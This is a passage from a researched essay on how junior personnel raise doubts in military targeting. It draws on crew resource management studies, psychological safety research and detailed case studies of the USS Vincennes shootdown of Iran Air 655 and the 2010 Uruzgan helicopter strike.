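The strict rule doesn't cover a captain who answers but is wrong. The KLM engineer asked his question twice and got a confident reply, so the rule would not have entitled anyone to take control. TeamSTEPPS, a teamwork course that the US Defense Department helped develop for medical staff, has a broader version. If two challenges don't produce an acceptable result, the objector takes stronger action or goes to a supervisor. An analyst could use this version because it doesn't require a second set of controls, but the attack may be over before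 the analyst can find a supervisor.

### Does the training work?

*Team Training in the Skies* (2001), by Eduardo Salas and colleagues, reviewed 58 published evaluations of CRM courses. Trainees generally liked the courses, learned from them and changed their behavior, but the review could not establish whether the courses had made flying safer. *Crew Resource Management Training Effectiveness* (2008), a meta-analysis by Paul O'Connor and colleagues, covered 16 evaluations and found large effects on attitudes and behavior and a medium effect on knowledge. An effect on accidents is much harder to show, because airline crashes are rare and many other things about flying have changed since 1981.

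In *Crew Resource Management and Mission Performance During MH-53J Combat Mission Training*, Thompson, Tourville and colleagues watched 16 crews of the MH-53J, a US special operations helicopter, fly a simulated raid on a prisoner-of-war compound. One observer rated each crew's CRM, and another separately rated how well the mission went. The two ratings had a correlation of .84, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That is very high for a study of human behavior, although with so few crews a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about .59 to .94.

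The study did not compare trained crews with untrained ones, so it can't show that a CRM course would improve a mission. Both observers also watched the same flights, so a crew may have seemed well coordinated because it flew well. The ratings covered planning, tactics and workload as well as speaking up. The category closest to dissent correlated with mission performance at .81. It included assertiveness, conflict resolution and legitimate ways to disagree, but also leadership and team-building, so the correlation doesn't isolate the value of objecting.

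The copilot's CRM was a better predictor of the mission's success (.86) than the aircraft commander's (.78) or the flight engineer's (.49). Thompson and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the copilots varied so much, from a recent graduate to a squadron commander. During the raid itself, one of the busiest phases, the commander's CRM was a better predictor than the copilot's. Most commanders became very directive in that phase, and the rest of the crew fed them information. The three best crews all had a strong leader, and none of the five weakest did. Everyone in the top crews also participated actively, which suggests that juniors can contribute under a strong commander.

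*Real Time Cockpit Resource Management (CRM) Training* (Kaiser, Eberhart and colleagues, 2010) describes a larger trial of the training itself, which gradually added four kinds of instruction to the initial course for Predator drone crews. Over 18 months, it involved 540 people in 27 classes. Trainees learned more, most clearly from better classroom teaching and a team exercise on laptops, and some of the improvement carried over to their training flights. The effect on operations was inconclusive because the evaluation period was short and the syllabus, the students' experience and the pace of operations all changed during the trial.

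### Whether it is safe to speak

A copilot who knows the four steps may still keep quiet if using them seems likely to damage their career. Amy Edmondson, who studies organizations at Harvard, has done much of the research on psychological safety, a team's shared belief that nobody will be punished or mocked for speaking up. In the 1990s she compared medication errors across hospital units and found, contrary to her expectation, that the better teams had more errors on record. She attributed this to nurses in those units being more willing to report mistakes, which meant that a low count could be a sign of fear. Similarly, a strike cell that never raises doubts with its commander may be afraid to do so.

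In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), Edmondson studied 51 teams in a manufacturing company. Members of teams with more psychological safety were more likely to ask for help, seek feedback and discuss errors, and teams that did these things performed better. The study is correlational, and success may also make a team feel safer.

Edmondson and Ingrid Nembhard looked more directly at status in *Making It Safe* (2006), a survey of 23 intensive care units for newborns. People in higher-status professions generally felt safer speaking up. The difference was smaller where the leading physicians invited and valued other people's contributions. A strike cell has similar differences between professions, as well as formal rank. Its commander could follow the physicians' example with almost no effort by asking for doubts at the start of a shift and thanking the first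 person who raises one, even if the doubt turns out to be wrong.

Crew resource management (CRM) training has limits in an armed force. A sergeant can't change employers as easily as a hospital nurse can, and the officer whose judgment the sergeant questions may also write the sergeant's next performance report. CRM courses can teach both people how rank discourages objections, but only the officer can convince the sergeant that objecting won't affect the report.

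### What a copilot has that an analyst lacks

Some of the gap between the cockpit and the strike cell is administrative. A pilot and a sensor operator fly the Predator with help from an intelligence specialist, but Kaiser and colleagues left the specialists out of their trial because the Air Force did not officially count them as flight crew. Under the U.S. Air Force manual, each major command decides who is a crew member. Global Strike Command, which operates bombers and nuclear missiles, includes flight surgeons and maintainers but does not name intelligence analysts. Commands could add them. Silverman and colleagues cite a 1995 proposal to extend crew training to the entire combat mission team, including intelligence.

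Other differences between aircrews and analysts would remain even if every analyst took the course. A copilot would die in the same crash as the captain, so the copilot has a strong reason to speak and the captain has a reason to believe the warning is sincere. An analyst who says nothing may share responsibility for a stranger's death but is not in danger from the strike. Shared danger is not always enough, however, since the KLM crew did not press their objections and all of them died.

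A copilot sits beside the captain, sees the same instruments and can point to them. An analyst may be on another continent and know the commander only as a voice or a name in a chat window. The commander can't see the analyst's face, and the analyst can't tell whether the commander has read a message. But distance may make the analyst less afraid of the commander's temper, and a typed warning leaves a record.

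The two-challenge rule depends on the copilot having a second set of controls. Some analysts can steer a sensor on an aircraft thousands of miles away, but they can't take over its weapons. An analyst is therefore more like the flight engineers at Tenerife and Portland, who had vital information but no flight controls and could only try to persuade the pilots.

A copilot can usually recommend something safe. If an approach looks wrong, the crew can go around, which takes a few minutes and some fuel. Holding fire often does as little harm, especially when the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow. But if people in the building are shooting at friendly troops, holding fire leaves those troops in danger. Delay can be dangerous in aviation too. At Portland, the captain's extra caution caused the crash, and the safe action was to land sooner.

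A commander can make the choice easier by settling it in advance. Dirk Maclean (2017), in *Shoot, Don't Shoot*, recommends that commanders tell their staff which mistake they would rather make. Orders that demand no civilian casualties and put the protection of troops above everything don't help an analyst when the two conflict. An order such as "if troops are not under fire and anyone doubts the building, wait" would give analysts something close to a go-around.

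### A guardian for the process

Maclean trained emergency managers before he designed a course called High Consequence Decision-Making for the Royal Australian Air Force. He began with the air force's most junior intelligence officers and airmen because, he argues, their judgments often settle a strike before the commander approves it. His example is the 2006 killing of Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq. The F-16s' part took 10 minutes, after more than 600 hours of airborne surveillance. An analyst who doubts a target therefore has many chances to say so before the last few minutes.

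Trainees play real people in past disasters, such as the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and decide whether to shoot. They work in small groups without grades or simulated combat stress, because experience suggested that people learn better in a relaxed setting. This should make it easier to practice disagreement, but it doesn't show trainees whether they could disagree while a colonel waits for an answer. Maclean calls the program a great success, though he is not an independent judge because he helped design it.

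Maclean's more original proposal is the "process guardian", a person in the operations center who watches how a decision is being made. The role came from incident management in the Australian dairy industry. He would not give it to the aircrew or the ground commander, because they are absorbed in the mission and already trying to prevent a disaster by doing their jobs well, and someone else has to judge whether they are succeeding.

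Before the mission, the guardian works out which catastrophic mistake is most likely and which safeguards prevent it. For example, earlier strikes may have been safe mainly because a controller on the ground could see every target. The guardian makes sure everyone knows this, then looks for situations in which the controller couldn't see the target. If a new plan calls for a strike on a building out of the controller's sight, the guardian can arrange another check, such as a second drone or a comparison of coordinates, hours before anyone has to fire.

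During the mission, the guardian keeps checking whether the safeguards, including CRM, still work. Air Force risk forms list CRM as protection against human error, but Maclean points out that its quality varies, and that a crew who have barely flown together may not have much of it. A guardian who can talk to both the aircraft and the ground commander could ask each to describe the situation. If the descriptions differ, something is wrong, even if nobody on either side has raised a doubt. This is a considerable advantage over challenge training, which depends on someone noticing the mistake.

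Maclean applies the idea to the 2015 US strike on a hospital in Kunduz and lists seven points over five days when a guardian could have intervened. He made the list knowing how the operation ended. A guardian on duty would see safeguards weaken in many missions that end well, and the commander would soon stop listening if the guardian treated every lapse as an emergency.

The guardian might handle large numbers of targets better than Israel's devil's advocate office could, because the guardian watches the process instead of investigating each building. At 340 strikes a day, one person could still notice that reviewers had begun to approve targets in one minute instead of ten, or that half the target folders contained no recent imagery. The guardian would then have to tell a senior officer to slow down in the middle of a campaign. Without the commander's backing in advance, a captain or major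 in that post would be in much the same position as the flight engineer who told his captain that fifteen minutes would run them low on fuel.

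## USS Vincennes, 1988: a doubt raised once

On July 3, 1988, the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. Two or three minutes before the captain fired, an officer in the ship's control room suggested that the approaching aircraft might be an airliner. The captain raised his hand to show that he had heard. Nobody else in the room disputed the crew's belief that the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter.

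Rear Admiral William Fogarty investigated the shootdown for US Central Command, the joint command in charge of American forces in the region. His report, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), draws on recordings from the ship's computers, so it can compare what the sensors showed with what the crew remembered.

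The *Vincennes* had reached the Persian Gulf five weeks earlier, during the Iran-Iraq War, when both countries were attacking merchant ships. It carried Aegis, the Navy's most advanced air-defense system, which could track many aircraft at once but could not identify their types. An Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked the US frigate *Stark* the year before, and orders issued since then allowed captains to fire before an enemy did. Intelligence reports warned of an Iranian attack around the July 4 weekend. Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, an airport that served both airliners and military aircraft.

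### Seven minutes

When Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas at 06:47 GMT, 27 minutes late, Captain Will Rogers and his crew were already firing at Iranian gunboats. They labeled the airliner "unknown assumed enemy", as standing orders required for every aircraft coming from Iran. A sailor checked the airline timetable but found no match. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, attributes this failure to the flight's delay, the dark room and a difference in time zones.

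The F-14 label came from a misread transponder, the device that answers a radio query with a code. Flight 655 sent only a Mode III code, which civilian aircraft use. The operator who checked it had to set his equipment to a particular distance, and the setting did not follow the aircraft as it moved. He left it set to the airport's distance for almost 90 seconds. The equipment probably picked up the code of a military plane on the ground. The crew associated that code with Iranian F-14s, and the operator announced an F-14 to the room.

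| Time (GMT) | Distance in nautical miles | Altitude in the ship's computer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 feet | The crew label the aircraft "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 feet | An operator reports an F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 feet | The *Vincennes* tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles; an officer says "possible COMAIR" |
| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 feet | Rogers holds his fire |
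| 06:53:45 | 15 | 11,000 feet | Rogers is about to hear that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54:05 | about 11 | 12,400 feet | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 feet | The first missile hits |

"COMAIR" was the crew's term for commercial aircraft. The officer who used it, whom the U.S. Naval Institute names as Lieutenant William Montford, had watched the track climb slowly through 8,000 or 9,000 feet. He jumped up and spoke to Rogers and Rogers's adviser on air threats. Rogers was also dealing with a jam in one of his two main guns, and the ship had turned so sharply at 30 knots to aim the other that books and equipment fell off the desks.

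Rogers held his fire at 20 miles because nobody had detected the radar signals he would expect from an attacking fighter. The altitudes he heard were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, when the tactical information coordinator, a sailor who relayed data about aircraft, began to report incorrectly that it was descending. Twenty to 30 seconds later, Rogers decided to fire. Fogarty estimated that Rogers made this decision about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat.

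Flight 655 never descended before the missiles hit it. The coordinator may have read the distance, which was falling, as the altitude. Rogers's explanation was that the crew confused two aircraft, and *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992) supports it. The *Vincennes* first tracked the airliner as number 4474, then adopted another ship's number for it, 4131. According to Cox, by the time Rogers asked about 4474, the computer had reassigned that number to a US Navy jet that was descending more than 100 miles away. Fogarty rejected the claim that track numbers were mixed up in the data link between ships, although his timeline shows an operator briefly selecting the distant jet. Under either explanation, anyone who read the altitude of track 4131 from a console could have exposed the mistake.

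### Why the doubt went no further

Montford's remark was what pilots are taught to call an alert, but it left out his evidence. He had seen the aircraft climbing, but according to the investigation he said only "possible COMAIR". He did not propose a check or ask Rogers to hold fire. Rogers raised his hand, which was a kind of answer, so even a strict two-challenge rule would not have entitled Montford to do more.

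Rogers relied on the air-defense officer beside him, who had also heard the remark. That officer's console showed the altitude increasing, but he passed on the coordinator's reports without looking at it. He told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, criticized him for trusting "one or two second class petty officers" over his own display.

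This officer was Rogers's best air-defense specialist. Rogers had moved him from his usual post to the seat beside his own and given that post to an inexperienced officer. Crist concluded that the change had removed a double check on the information reaching Rogers. The coordinator thought the new officer was weak, so he took it on himself to keep everyone aware of the aircraft. He repeated his warnings whenever the internal voice circuit was free, and by the end he was reportedly yelling.

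The coordinator had queried the transponder again after the F-14 report and received only a Mode III code. Iranian military aircraft sometimes used Mode III too, so the result didn't rule out a fighter, but it should have made one seem less likely. Navy medical experts suggested that he had unconsciously distorted later information to fit his expectations, an extreme form of confirmation bias they called "scenario fulfillment".

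The crew also treated silence as agreement. The air-defense officer took the failure of the ship's intelligence room to contradict the F-14 report as one sign of a threat. He and others believed that the room had also reported an F-14, which its staff denied. By that reasoning, anyone who kept a doubt private made the F-14 identification seem more certain.

### What the *Sides* could see

The frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, received virtually the same information as the *Vincennes* through a data link, but its crew was not fighting gunboats. Its captain, Commander David Carlson, asked whether the supposed F-14 was sending out radar signals and learned that it was not. The aircraft was also slow and climbing, and he knew of no case of an F-14 attacking a ship. He told his tactical action officer, who ran the control room, that it was not a threat.

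Carlson then heard Rogers announce over the radio that he would shoot. Carlson went through the evidence again and reached the same conclusion, but he began to doubt himself because Rogers had an Aegis cruiser with an intelligence team aboard. He later told the U.S. Naval Institute that he had thought, "He must know something I don't know." Carlson was still trying to work out why he might be wrong when Rogers fired.

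Two of Carlson's specialists had better evidence than he did. They told investigators that they had read the airliner's code, recognized a "haj" flight, as crews called the regular service, and reported this to the tactical action officer, who did not recall hearing it. Carlson learned of it only after the missiles had been fired. Cox writes that Carlson had judged the aircraft to be an airliner, but Carlson called it only a "non-threat" in both his own account and his statement to the investigation. He might have been more willing to interrupt if he had also known about the code.

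Carlson deferred to the better-equipped *Vincennes*, which is often sensible. It failed here because Rogers was acting on spoken reports that contradicted his ship's own sensors, and Carlson had no way to know that. The admiral in Bahrain who approved the shot had no working data link and also trusted Rogers and Aegis. Rogers trusted his adviser, who trusted the coordinator. The Aegis data was accurate throughout, but each of them assumed that someone closer to the data had checked it.

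Carlson was poorly placed in the chain of command to raise a doubt. At about 06:51 the commander of the destroyer squadron put the *Sides* under Rogers's tactical control. Rogers was also the air-defense commander for the whole force, so the officer who would normally judge a doubt about an aircraft was the one preparing to shoot it down.

### The protest of June 2

A month earlier, Carlson had seen someone successfully object to an order from Rogers. On June 2, the second day of the *Vincennes*'s first Gulf patrol, an Iranian frigate stopped a cargo ship to search it, as international law allowed. Rogers took tactical control of the *Sides* and ordered it to take position about 1,500 yards behind the Iranian ship. Captain Robert Hattan, who was about to hand the *Sides* over to Carlson, protested by radio that this would inflame the situation and recommended de-escalation. Headquarters in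 Bahrain agreed, released the *Sides* from Rogers's control, and told the *Vincennes* to back off and observe.

Hattan and Carlson gave this account to the U.S. Naval Institute four years later. In his memoir, Rogers presented himself as the cautious one and dated the incident June 14, though he later accepted the earlier date.

Hattan was objecting to an order about his own ship. Rogers needed him to carry out the plan, but needed nothing from Carlson on July 3. Hattan argued that an Iranian captain who was alone and could see American ships and aircraft closing in might panic. He didn't need better sensors than Rogers to make that argument, and a staff officer in Bahrain could judge it without a radar picture. Hattan also offered an alternative with almost no downside, and he was a captain like Rogers, while Carlson was one rank lower.

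Most importantly, Hattan's protest reached people who could overrule Rogers. Carlson could have reached them too, since he heard Rogers tell them that he intended to fire. A short message that the *Sides* had tracked the aircraft climbing and detected no sign of a threat would have given headquarters its only independent information. But Carlson had less than three minutes to act. If he was wrong and the admiral listened to him, the delay could have cost American lives.

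### Would a stronger challenge have mattered?

Admiral William Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the mistaken label made little difference. In his endorsement of the investigation, he reasoned that without it the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have been obliged to treat it the same way. In his view, a civilian code and a route inside an air corridor proved little, because an attacker could use both as cover. Crowe also doubted that the false altitude report had been decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching from a military airfield during a gunfight and had not answered repeated warnings.

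Carlson told investigators that the available information was enough to prevent the shootdown if people had processed it properly. He included himself in that criticism. He said that if he had pressed for another look and his specialists had come forward, he might have told Rogers that the aircraft seemed to be an airliner.

The two men applied different standards. Crowe asked whether anyone could have proved in time that the aircraft was harmless, and almost certainly nobody could have. But the rules of engagement required positive identification before an attack unless the aircraft committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. A challenger therefore only had to cast doubt on the signs of hostile intent, and the reported dive was one of the strongest. Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful indicators that an aircraft meant no harm. Crist thought the last report of a descent "may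 have been pivotal", and Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the ship's computer alone.

Rogers had already waited at 20 miles because evidence was missing. A warning such as "It's climbing, check the altitude" would have taken about two seconds to say, and his adviser could have confirmed it at a glance. It might still have failed in a room full of shouting, but it would have had a better chance than a suggestion without evidence. Montford spoke more than two minutes before Rogers heard the false reports, so his one remark could not have answered them. Montford later testified that he never saw any sign of a descent. That evidence would have been most useful in the last half minute.

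An objection raised before the airliner took off would have had more time to take effect. The U.S. Naval Institute argues that Rogers created much of the time pressure himself by chasing the gunboats at high speed into Iranian waters. Earlier that morning, according to Cox, the destroyer squadron commander had countermanded Rogers's first move toward the area, and Rogers headed back there only after a gunboat fired near his helicopter. When headquarters later gave Rogers permission to fire on the boats, Carlson and his second-in-command gave each other a thumbs-down. Carlson mentions no objection to headquarters at that point either.

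### What changed afterwards

Some of the remedies addressed the crew's starting assumptions. Crist said he would correct the order that all aircraft from Iran be treated as assumed enemies. The task force also revised its radio warnings, which had not made clear to pilots which aircraft they were for. Fogarty recommended leaving the rules of engagement unchanged.

Other proposals concerned equipment. The large screens in front of Rogers and his adviser could not show altitude, so people had to read it from a smaller console or hear it from someone else. Fogarty asked the Navy to reconsider that design, and Crowe suggested a display that showed whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Fogarty also wanted the transponder reader to follow a selected aircraft automatically, which would prevent the error behind the F-14 label.

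Fogarty recommended exercises in which some approaching targets behaved like airliners, and a study of how stress affects crews on ships like the *Vincennes*. Crist proposed adding human stress to battle simulations. The Navy later funded Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, a research program on how ships' teams make decisions and how to train and equip them better. Dotterway thought the emphasis on stress was partly misplaced. In her analysis, the crew's main problem was a lack of corrective feedback that would have shown them they had merged two aircraft into one.

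None of the published recommendations told officers what to do with a colleague's doubt. Crowe came closest, writing that the senior air-defense officers should confirm or reject important reports, especially those that change the tactical picture just before the captain fires. That check would have caught the false report of a descent, and as a routine duty it would not depend on a lieutenant speaking up twice.

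The military's treatment of the people involved gave officers less reason to object. According to the U.S. Department of Defense papers, Crist had censured one officer, but Crowe advised against it and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had the censure withdrawn. Trainor (1988) read Carlucci's approval of the findings as a signal that the Pentagon would not second-guess captains who acted to defend their ships in the Gulf. In the Los Angeles Times' *No Room for Error in Navy's Mission*, a senior defense official said that if anyone deserved punishment, it was over the *Stark*, whose crew had failed to defend their ship. An officer could easily conclude that wrongly holding fire would hurt a career more than wrongly firing.

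Rogers later received the Legion of Merit. Carlson criticized the cruiser in a naval magazine in 1989, and the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes* quotes his view that restraint "was not her long suit". Fellow officers wrote to him in support, but the Navy's leaders did not back him.

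## Uruzgan, 2010: analysts' reports of children

On February 21, 2010, two US Army helicopters destroyed three vehicles in the mountains of Uruzgan province, in southern Afghanistan, and killed at least 15 civilians. More than three hours earlier, video analysts in Florida had reported a child beside one of the vehicles. They had far longer to be heard than Montford did on the *Vincennes*, but he was in the same room as his captain, while they could not speak to the officer who ordered the strike. Other people reworded the analysts' reports before they reached him.

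The two SUVs and a pickup truck held more than 30 people, four of them younger than six, according to Cockburn's *Kill Chain*. Most were Hazaras, a minority the Taliban had long persecuted, and they were traveling together for safety. They included shopkeepers, students and people on their way to medical appointments.

At about 03:00 a US Special Forces team had landed near the village of Khod with 50 Afghan police and soldiers to look for a bomb factory. Its interpreters heard radio messages calling Taliban fighters together for an attack. At 04:54 the crew of an AC-130 gunship reported the vehicles, five or six kilometers to the north. The team's air controller, an Air Force sergeant who directed aircraft for the ground commander, replied, "Those vehicles are bad." The vehicles' only connection to the messages was that they were in the area and heading roughly toward Khod.

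Much of what the Americans said that morning is public. Cloud, Moore and Welsh (2011) published the official transcript of the drone crew's conversations and radio calls in *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack*. Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated for the Army, compiled a file of more than 2,000 pages. The geographer Derek Gregory used both to write the fullest account of the night, in two essays on the blog Geographical Imaginations, *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020) and *Under Afghan Skies (3)*.

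### Who could speak to whom

The gunship left at 05:34, short of fuel. The Americans then followed the vehicles by video from one Predator drone, which a crew flew from Nevada. Analysts in Florida, called screeners, watched the same video and typed what they saw into a chat room.

| Who | Where | Saw the video? | Whom they could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners | Hurlburt Field, Florida | Yes | The drone crew and Kandahar, by chat |
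| Drone crew | Creech Air Force Base, Nevada | Yes | The screeners and Kandahar, by chat; the air controller, by radio |
| Air controller and ground commander | Khod | No | The drone and helicopter crews, by radio; Kandahar, by satellite |
| Special Forces command post | Kandahar | Yes | The drone crew and screeners, by chat; Bagram, by phone; the ground commander, if his satellite equipment was on |
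| Higher command post | Bagram | Yes | Kandahar, by phone |
| Helicopter crews | In the air or at nearby bases | No | The air controller, by radio |

The ground commander, an Army captain, had the authority to order the strike but could see neither the video nor the chat. He had left behind a laptop that would have shown him both, because it was impractical on the move and analysts with a ten-foot screen were already watching for him. The drone crew didn't know he was without it. Gregory points out that not seeing the video or chat made the commander unusually dependent on the pilot's choice of words.

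The screeners couldn't hear the pilot's radio calls. Their supervisor in Florida told McHale that what the drone crew told the troops on the ground was "the biggest wild card". A screener who reported a child therefore had no way to find out whether the ground commander had heard about it.

### From "child" to "adolescent"

At 05:36 the screeners typed that they saw at least one child near an SUV. A minute later they added that the child was helping the men load it. The crew's mission intelligence coordinator, who handled the chat, read the messages aloud. The sensor operator, who controlled the camera, swore and asked where. He doubted that even these people would "have kids out at this hour" and conceded only "maybe a teenager". The pilot said the child was guilty for helping the men. He asked, "Why didn't he say possible child?" and complained that the screeners were quicker to report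 children than rifles.

At 05:38 the screeners reported two children at the SUV. The coordinator read this out and added that he hadn't seen two children. The pilot then told the air controller by radio that the screeners were reporting a "possible rifle" in the pickup and "two possible children in the SUV".

The pilot later explained that the crew said "possible" whenever they were unsure of a screener's call. They had some reason to trust their own view, since the picture was clearest in Nevada. But the controller had no way to know that the doubt came from the crew. The sergeant who read the chat log to investigators maintained that the screeners had called everything "possible" before the strike, but Gregory notes that none of the messages the sergeant read out contained the word.

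The controller acknowledged the report and repeated the ground commander's plan to let the vehicles come close and then "take out the whole lot of them". At 05:40 the screeners wrote that a man had helped a child into the back of the SUV. The crew thought they saw a scuffle in the pickup, and the pilot reported the "potential use of human shields" without consulting Florida. Their squadron commander later argued that this phrase would have made everyone more cautious about shooting. The phrase suggested that some people in the vehicles might be innocent, but it also implied that the others were Taliban.

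The passengers stopped to pray at 06:17, which the crew took as another sign that they were fighters. When the screeners identified an adolescent there, the sensor operator replied that "teenagers can fight". The screeners also confirmed weapons during the stop, but none of the passengers was armed, according to *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021).

By 07:08 the vehicles had turned west, and the controller wondered whether they were trying to outflank his team or avoid it. The chief screener typed that they seemed to be leaving the area. The coordinator answered that it was too soon to tell. She added that they were "too far away from blue forces to be flanking", meaning coalition troops, and he replied that jets had frightened them earlier. The pilot did not pass on either message. He told investigators that treating the vehicles as a threat was "the most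 conservative call", because it protected the troops on the ground. As at Tenerife, a rule about unanswered challenges would not have helped, because the screener received an answer to both of hers.

At 07:38 the pilot reported 21 "military-aged males", no females and "two possible children". This time the controller asked whether they were "teenagers or toddlers". The sensor operator, without asking the screeners, said he thought they were about 12, and the pilot radioed "early teens". A minute later the screeners agreed to "adolescents", and soon afterwards they counted only one. The controller said he would tell the ground commander, but added that "12-13 years old with a weapon is just as dangerous". None of the screeners' published messages mentions a child with a weapon.

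The word "adolescent" meant different things in Florida and Afghanistan. The chief screener applied it to children who looked between 7 and 13, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations*. The controller told McHale that an adolescent was "someone that is 15 years old, a young adult". He had served beside Afghan soldiers and police of about that age and thought a military-age male could be as young as 13. The screeners may have thought the new word only gave a more exact age, but the controller took it to mean a possible fighter.

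Nobody on this route formally rejected the report. The crew disliked it but passed it on, and the controller promised to do the same. The screeners received a series of small corrections and accepted the last one. A formal rejection might have prompted them to appeal to someone else.

### Why the screeners did not press harder

The chief screener was a civilian employee of SAIC, a company with a $49 million contract to help the Air Force analyze drone video. She supervised six enlisted analysts, including her husband. She told McHale that it was not her job to second-guess commanders. She also thought the passengers might be hostile, and had learned in training that fighters pray before an attack. The strike surprised her, so she probably hadn't realized how little time was left.

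After the strike, the Army's Special Operations Command suggested that contractors might avoid definite judgments for fear of losing business. The screener's testimony partly supports this. She said she had to be completely comfortable with any assessment, because her employer would act on a complaint from the Air Force. But McHale rejected the argument and found that nothing the screeners did or failed to do had harmed the decision. The chat messages mostly support his view, since someone who wanted to avoid definite judgments would be unlikely to type "two children" without a qualifier. Working for a contractor might help explain why she later accepted a milder word, but so might the blurry picture, which she said limited how much analysis anyone could do.

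Her civilian status was also a reason to keep her off the radio. Duane Thompson, an Air Force lawyer, had warned in 2008 that letting civilians pass targeting information directly to pilots would violate the laws of war. He thought anyone who relayed a target's identification to the people about to attack it should be in uniform. The same objection would apply to a direct line from her to the air controller, but not to one from the enlisted analysts on her team, who had no line to him either.

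### The command posts

The reports of children also reached Kandahar, where the staff had the video on a large screen and could read the chat. The officer on duty was a captain who had been in the job for three weeks and had received little training for it. He was filling in for a major who had gone to help plan another operation. The captain's commander called him "barely adequate". The three more senior officers were all asleep. The director of the operations center said that the night's events had met the set criteria for waking them, but the captain told investigators he "didn't feel at that point it was necessary to wake anyone". The command post's log stops at 05:36, the minute of the first report of a child, and does not resume for two hours.

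Each command post also had a military lawyer, but nobody contacted either of them during the night. The staff at Kandahar normally called theirs after a declaration of "troops in contact", meaning that soldiers are exchanging fire with the enemy. The ground commander had asked for an "AirTIC", an unofficial version that brings in aircraft as a precaution. The staff knew that nobody was shooting at him, so they did not start the emergency procedure. But the request reached the helicopter crews without the word that marked it as a precaution. They took it for an ordinary declaration of troops in contact and took off believing that the team was about to be overrun. In one radio message they even mentioned heavy weapons, which nobody had seen in the vehicles. The report of children had also changed on its way down to the ground commander, gaining the word "possible".

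A more experienced captain took over at Kandahar at 07:35, and his predecessor told him about "one or two kids". Unsure whether the rules allowed a strike, he fetched the lawyer, Captain Brad Cowan, who arrived shortly after 08:00. Cowan read a printout of the chat on his way and then watched the video. He advised that there were not enough grounds for an airstrike, because the vehicles were moving away and he saw no sign of hostile intent. The reported children also concerned him, because he thought the picture was so poor that anyone the screeners could identify as a child "must be fairly young". The drone crew had cited the same poor picture as a reason to doubt that there were any children.

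Waking a senior officer did not guarantee caution. At Bagram, a phone call woke Colonel Gus Benton, who commanded Special Forces across the country. He walked into his operations center and asked, "Have we dropped?" His deputy defended the ground commander's decision to wait, but Benton disagreed. He hadn't looked at a map and believed the vehicles were approaching Khod, when they were driving away from it. At 08:20 he phoned Lieutenant Colonel Brian Petit, the commander at Kandahar, who understood that Benton wanted a strike. Nobody at Bagram consulted the lawyer there.

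After Petit heard Cowan's advice and learned how far away the vehicles were, he and his staff decided to send other helicopters to stop and search them. The ground commander did not know about this decision. To reach him, the staff would have had to send a chat message to the drone crew. The crew's pilot would then have radioed the controller, who would have asked the commander to switch on his satellite phone. Meanwhile, the commander had received more intelligence that two enemy groups were joining up, and he concluded that they were surrounding him.

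He insisted that between 08:20 and 08:30 he told Kandahar he was about to clear the helicopters to fire. McHale's team couldn't confirm this because their records of his pre-strike reports stopped at 06:50. The captain on duty said he would have stopped the attack if he had known. The controller cleared the helicopters at 08:43, and they struck two or three minutes later.

The helicopter crews stopped firing when they saw brightly colored clothing, which suggested women. The drone crew reported women within six minutes of the strike and children within 25. *5000 dollars and one goat* (Dead Wild Roses, 2015) reposted an account in which the sensor operator on duty at 09:15 looked at one of the survivors and said, "Younger than an adolescent to me." He was probably a relief operator, since the man who had guessed "about twelve" was on a scheduled break.

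### The toll and the reprimands

US investigators counted 15 or 16 dead, while elders from the victims' villages named 23. The official summary, U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), lists "up to 23" killed and 12 injured, and the Army paid compensation for 23 deaths. Commanders took nearly 12 hours to report the civilian casualties, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians*, although the drone's video had shown women and children at the scene.

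McHale concluded that the strike was within the rules of engagement but violated the intent of an order from General Stanley McChrystal, the commander in Afghanistan, to limit airstrikes that might kill civilians. He criticized the drone crew for "inaccurate and unprofessional reporting" and said they had ignored or downplayed signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. He also faulted the command posts for leaving the captain at Khod without the analysis he needed. He recommended banning the term "military-aged male" because it had come to imply that a man was hostile.

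McChrystal reprimanded four officers, including battalion and brigade leaders, and admonished two junior officers. The Army investigation could not recommend discipline for the drone crew, who belonged to the Air Force, so McChrystal asked the Air Force to investigate them. Brigadier General Robert Otto did so and conceded that the crew's "faulty communications clouded the picture", but he found no improper bias toward attacking.

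### The drone crew or the system?

Otto's conclusion is hard to reconcile with the transcript. One of McHale's investigators counted 19 passages in which the crew seemed predisposed to confirm a target, and 13 in which they altered the screeners' assessments to match. The crew's squadron commander replied that the controller had been eager for a strike before the crew joined in. The commander was right about the order of events, because the controller had called the vehicles "bad" before the drone's camera was on them. At 05:12 the controller told the crew that the team needed to destroy "all the people associated with them".

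Gregory accepts part of both arguments. In his reading, other people had already decided that the vehicles were a threat, and the drone crew enthusiastically added to the case. He considers what happened at Kandahar and Bagram as important as the crew's desire to attack. He argues that most critics have overlooked those events because they rely on the transcript, which records the crew's private remarks but almost nothing from the command posts.

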